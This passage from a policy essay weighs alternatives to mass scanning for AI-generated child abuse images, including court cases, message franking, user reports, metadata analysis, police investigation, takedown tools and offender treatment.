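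The children's charity Barnardo's supported the plan on the condition that the system supports children who share nude photos of themselves rather than criminalising them. Its research found that about one in seven girls aged 13 to 15 had been asked to share such a photo. This is a strong reason to keep the filter's results on the phone, because a nude picture that a 15-year-old takes of herself is illegal, and a filter that reported illegal pictures would report her for taking it.

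## What can be done without scanning everyone?

Suppose a man downloads an open-weight model, makes abuse images on his own computer and never sends them to anyone. Neither a scanner in a messaging app nor a nudity filter on his phone would find them. The IWF warns that custom models for making this material can run offline on ordinary home computers, which makes detection and enforcement exceptionally difficult.

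### Images that never leave the computer

To find this man by technical means, a government would have to monitor general-purpose computers or control what people run on them. Monitoring would require a classifier that examined the pictures on every PC, and it would make the same mistakes about family photographs as a classifier on a phone. Control would mean restricting PCs to approved software and AI models. People can now install almost anything on a PC, including a different operating system, and such a rule would have to take that freedom away from everyone, including programmers and scientists.

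No government seems to have proposed either measure as a way to find privately made AI images. China's 2009 order for filtering software on new PCs targeted pornography in general, and Lord Nash's amendment would only have let ministers add other devices later. In December 2025, British officials told the *Financial Times* that nudity blocking could also be applied to desktop computers, according to MacDailyNews' *UK government to ‘encourage’ Apple and Google to include nudity-blocking software* (2025). But under the plan announced in June 2026, the man could turn the filter off by proving his age.

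Mandatory filters might be limited to people with convictions. aggregoctt's *UK to “encourage” Apple and Google to put nudity-blocking systems on phones* says officials wanted to require child sex offenders to keep the nudity filter on. That would leave everyone else's devices alone.

The best-known supporters of scanning don't ask for searches of home computers either. The IWF's upload prevention checks files that people send, and *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* is about messaging and social media services. So although the private user is the strongest example of why controls on AI models can fail, his case is a weak argument for the kinds of scanning that people propose.

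American law creates another difficulty. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the government couldn't prosecute Steven Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, explained that two Supreme Court decisions bound the court. One, from 1969, protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The other, from 2002, rejected arguments for banning virtual abuse images much like those the government made in this case. A 1990 decision allows bans on possessing images of actual children, but the government conceded that Anderegg's images showed none.

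Lee had "some concerns" about these distinctions, now that AI can produce images virtually indistinguishable from photographs, but wrote that only the Supreme Court could change them. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. Until it does, scanning American homes for wholly synthetic images might mean searching for something people have a constitutional right to keep. The ruling doesn't protect fakes of real children, and Anderegg still faces a charge of producing the images.

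### How four investigations began

Police found Anderegg because he allegedly shared images on Instagram. In October 2023, Meta told NCMEC that a user had sent what looked like AI-generated abuse images to a child's account. Police traced the sender's account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices with a warrant. The government says he had made hundreds of images with a model on his own laptop.

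Supporters of scanning can fairly point out that Meta could read the message. If the chat had been end-to-end encrypted, the child would probably have had to report it.

In three other recent American cases, the first lead came from a person. In December 2024 a student at a Georgia high school told the school's resource officer that the man who filled the drinks machines had asked her for pictures through a social media app. Deputies searched his home, car and devices and found hundreds of abuse images and videos, including altered pictures of local children whom the deputies recognised. According to WSB-TV's *Student report led to man’s child sexual exploitation case* (2026), the case involved more than 150 underage victims. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 60 years, 40 of them in custody.

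A Utah case began when a victim told police that a man had sexually explicit photographs of her without her consent. Police got a warrant for his phone and found about 20 photographs of children aged 12 to 17, altered to make the children look nude. He had put the first of these on the phone shortly after finishing probation for voyeurism, according to the Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026).

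In one of the four cases, a man in Alaska told police that an airman he had met on a dating site was sexually interested in children, and gave them their messages. The two men had discussed watching abuse material together, so police searched the informant's phone and later his home. They found a collection of abuse material that included AI-generated images, according to Alaska Native News' *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography* (2026).

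Police began each of these three investigations over something other than a complaint about AI-generated images, and found the fakes when they searched the man's devices. Many of the children in the Georgia pictures presumably did not know the pictures existed.

These four cases show that people who make AI-generated material may give themselves away through their other behaviour. They can't show how often this happens, because there are so few of them and because prosecutors publicise their successes, while offenders whom nobody reports remain unknown. There was also an earlier chance to stop the man in Georgia, because he altered the photographs with online apps and bots whose operators could have refused his requests.

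### Proving that a reported message is real

The recipient of an end-to-end encrypted message can still report it to the company, as Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) points out. Users can report a newly generated image as easily as an old one, because they don't need a list of known images or a classifier to recognize it.

The company can't easily tell whether a report is genuine. Bob might invent a message to get Alice into trouble, or Alice might send him an abuse image and then claim he invented it. Facebook addressed this with message franking, named after the marks that post offices put on letters. It uses two codes, one added by the sender's app and one by Facebook, according to an abstract published by the University of Oxford.

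A version with small numbers shows how it works. Suppose Alice's message is the number 42:

1. Alice's app picks a random number, 17, and keeps the last two digits of 3 × 42 + 7 × 17. The sum is 245, which leaves 45. The app encrypts the 42 and the 17, and attaches the 45 where Facebook can see it.
2. Facebook multiplies the 45 by a secret number, 13, and keeps the last two digits of the result, 85. It adds the 85 to the message and passes everything on to Bob.
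3. Bob's app decrypts the 42 and the 17 and checks that they produce 45. If they don't, the app rejects the message, so Alice can't send him something he would be unable to report.
4. If Bob reports the message, his app sends Facebook all four numbers. Facebook repeats both calculations and confirms that the message passed through its system.

Facebook can't learn anything about the message from the 45, because any message could have produced it with a suitable random number. If Bob changes the message to 43 and keeps the 17, he gets 48 instead of 45. He would then need Facebook's code for 48, which he can't calculate without the secret number. In this small version, he could cheat by claiming that the random number was 88, which gives 45 again. Real systems use calculations that make such a substitute infeasible to find.

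Facebook's first design had a flaw that could let a sender bypass the third step, but cryptographers have since developed versions with strong evidence of security (Namavari and Ristenpart, *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, 2025). The codes are convincing evidence only to the people in the conversation and the moderator (*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, 2025). This protects privacy if somebody leaks a message, but a court would presumably have to rely on the company's word that a report was genuine. Franking also can't show whether a picture is a photograph or a fake.

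A more serious weakness for grooming cases is that ordinary franking verifies individual messages but not the conversation around them. If a girl writes "OK", it matters whether she is answering "See you at school" or "Send me a picture". Someone who reports a chat can leave out messages, and even precise timestamps don't prove that the girl had received the demand before she replied.

Namavari and Ristenpart designed a system to fix this. The service counts how many messages each person has sent and received, which takes only four numbers for a conversation between two people, and includes the current counts in its codes. If someone reports an adult's first, second and fifth messages, the moderator can see that the third and fourth are missing. The moderator can also see which messages each person had received before replying. A child could include her own side of the conversation, or report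 only part of it. The researchers proved the design secure under standard assumptions, but how much it would help children depends on whether services adopt it and children use it.

### Who reports?

Companies have rated user reports well below scanning for finding child abuse images. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) describes a 2021 survey of 13 people from 11 companies and organisations, whose services included WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's messaging. All 13 said their services used user reports, and nine said their services scanned content automatically. Pfefferkorn then asked them which technique was most useful against each kind of abuse.

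| Type of abuse | Automated scanning | User reports | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Grooming and other sexual exploitation of children | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Harassment, threats and extortion | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The rest didn't know or didn't answer. The survey was small and unrepresentative, and it didn't define "most useful". It also predates today's image generators and default encryption on Messenger. But the differences between the rows make sense, because a person being threatened has a reason to complain and two offenders swapping pictures don't. AI-generated material falls into more than one row, since a blackmailer may threaten a child with a fake nude.

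Later figures also suggest that user reports don't replace scanning. Facebook's reports fell sharply after it encrypted Messenger, which wouldn't have happened if users had reported everything its scanners used to find. But not every lost report is a lost chance to catch an abuser. Levy and Robinson write that many reports to NCMEC seem to result from people sharing an abuse image in disgust or as a misguided joke, and that these reports are filtered out before they reach Britain's National Crime Agency.

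Companies could improve their tools for reporting abuse without changing encryption. Pfefferkorn cites a 2021 survey by Thorn in which most of the children were confident that they could use reporting tools, but fewer than half had used them to report a potentially harmful encounter. Many felt that none of the usual menu options fitted some sexual encounters. In Pfefferkorn's own survey, only eight of the 12 services with reporting tools said that users could specifically report child abuse images, while 11 let them report spam.

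### Metadata

An encrypted service may still have metadata, which is information about messages other than their content, such as who contacts whom, when and from where. It might detect, for example, that a new account has contacted dozens of children and that most of them have rejected it. Meta's *Connect with confidence* says the company uses machine learning to find and disable accounts that interact inappropriately with children.

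Such an account could belong to an abuser or a spammer. A company can close it without knowing which, since neither should be contacting children, but the difference matters a great deal to the police. Levy and Robinson point out that a tip based only on a computer's suspicion gives officers no evidence of a crime, so they would be unlikely to get permission for surveillance or an arrest. When Meta encrypted Messenger, the National Crime Agency similarly said that metadata would "rarely, if ever" provide enough evidence for a search warrant, according to CyberInsider's *Messenger and Facebook get Signal based end to end encryption*.

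*Outside Looking In* (2021), a report by the American digital rights group CDT, is more optimistic. It concludes that user reports and metadata analysis can detect significant amounts of abuse on encrypted services, including CSAM, but calls for more research on how well they work. The disagreement is partly about whether the aim is to disrupt abuse or to support police investigations, because a service can disrupt an abuser's contact with children on much weaker evidence than police need to search his house.

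Metadata is least useful for detecting AI-generated images shared among friends. A boy who sends a fake nude to his classmates may have the same messaging pattern as one who sends them his homework.

Analysing metadata is also a way of watching everyone. Meta's *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021) says the company can tell police, when they ask, whom a user contacted and where the user was when sending a message. Such records could expose an affair or a journalist's source without anyone reading the messages. A service that analyses all its users' contacts to find a few abusers is not searching only suspects, even though it never opens anyone's pictures.

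Some changes to a service's design need no analysis at all. Levy and Robinson note that a platform is of limited use to offenders looking for victims if it doesn't let people search for strangers with particular characteristics. Ramokapane and colleagues want designers to treat children as legitimate users and build in their safety from the start, but their paper sets out principles and a research agenda and doesn't test a product. A design that keeps strangers away from children would help against grooming and blackmail, but not against a fake made by a classmate.

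### Forums, payments and warrants

People who trade abuse images have to find one another, so undercover officers can look for them in the same places. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against AI-generated CSAM, led by Danish police. The main suspect had run a website where users made a small online payment for a password to see images he had generated. Police in 19 countries identified 273 suspects.

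Investigators can trace payments to identify customers as well as sellers. American investigators traced bitcoin payments to an abuse site run from South Korea, and in 2019 the US Justice Department announced that police around the world had arrested 337 of its users and rescued at least 23 children. That site mostly held recordings of real abuse, but the method would work equally well for finding people who pay for synthetic images or custom models, though not those who trade material for free.

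Once police have a suspect, a warrant lets them search a phone or computer where the pictures are already readable, so encrypted messaging is less of an obstacle. They can also look for image generators. Britain's border checks look only for known images, so they would miss images a traveller had generated.

This kind of police work is slow. The Georgia and Alaska cases each took nearly two years from the first report to the sentence, and Anderegg's was still in the courts after almost three. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* reports that in 2021 more than 6,500 people in Britain were arrested or attended police interviews voluntarily over child abuse offences, and that the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. The paper gives no figure for how many of those results came from companies' reports, because Britain didn't have the data to connect them.

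Police will never have time to reach every offender, which is an argument against relying entirely on targeted investigations. The same shortage is a reason not to expect too much from scanning, which would give officers more leads to investigate without increasing their number.

### Getting a picture taken down

A child may care more about stopping a picture from spreading than about a prosecution. NCMEC's Take It Down service computes a fingerprint of the picture on her own phone or computer, so she doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. Participating companies then use the fingerprint to look for copies on their public or unencrypted services. This can work for an AI-generated fake just as it does for a photograph.

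This is technically similar to client-side scanning, but the child chooses the picture and asks for the search. She needs a copy of the picture, though, and if a classmate generates another fake, it will have a new fingerprint. The service also can't remove copies from encrypted chats or hard drives.

Companies can discourage some people from spreading abuse images. Small-scale Facebook research, which Pfefferkorn cites, found three "non-malicious" sharers of such images for every malicious one. Meta has warned people that sharing them causes harm and has legal consequences, even if they do it out of outrage. Warnings make sense for people who think they are raising the alarm, but are unlikely to deter committed offenders.

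### Help before an offence

Some people who are sexually attracted to children, or who already look at abuse images, want to stop before the police find them. Stop It Now, a helpline run by the British charity the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, takes anonymous calls from people worried about their own thoughts or behaviour. A prevention service would probably lose many callers if it reported everyone who rang, because callers have to trust that they will stay anonymous.

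There is some evidence that treatment can help. Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute tested online cognitive behavioural therapy on 160 people who used child abuse images, recruited largely on the dark web. The results, published in 2022, showed that people who received the therapy reduced their viewing time more than those who received a placebo. The difference was small, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports. The trial did not measure whether the therapy reduced the making of images with AI, and it might work better or worse for people who generate their own.

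Treatment is one of the few measures that could reach a man who makes abuse images alone on his computer, because he can seek help even if nobody else knows what he is doing. But it reaches only people willing to ask for it, and it can't replace an investigation when a child is in danger.
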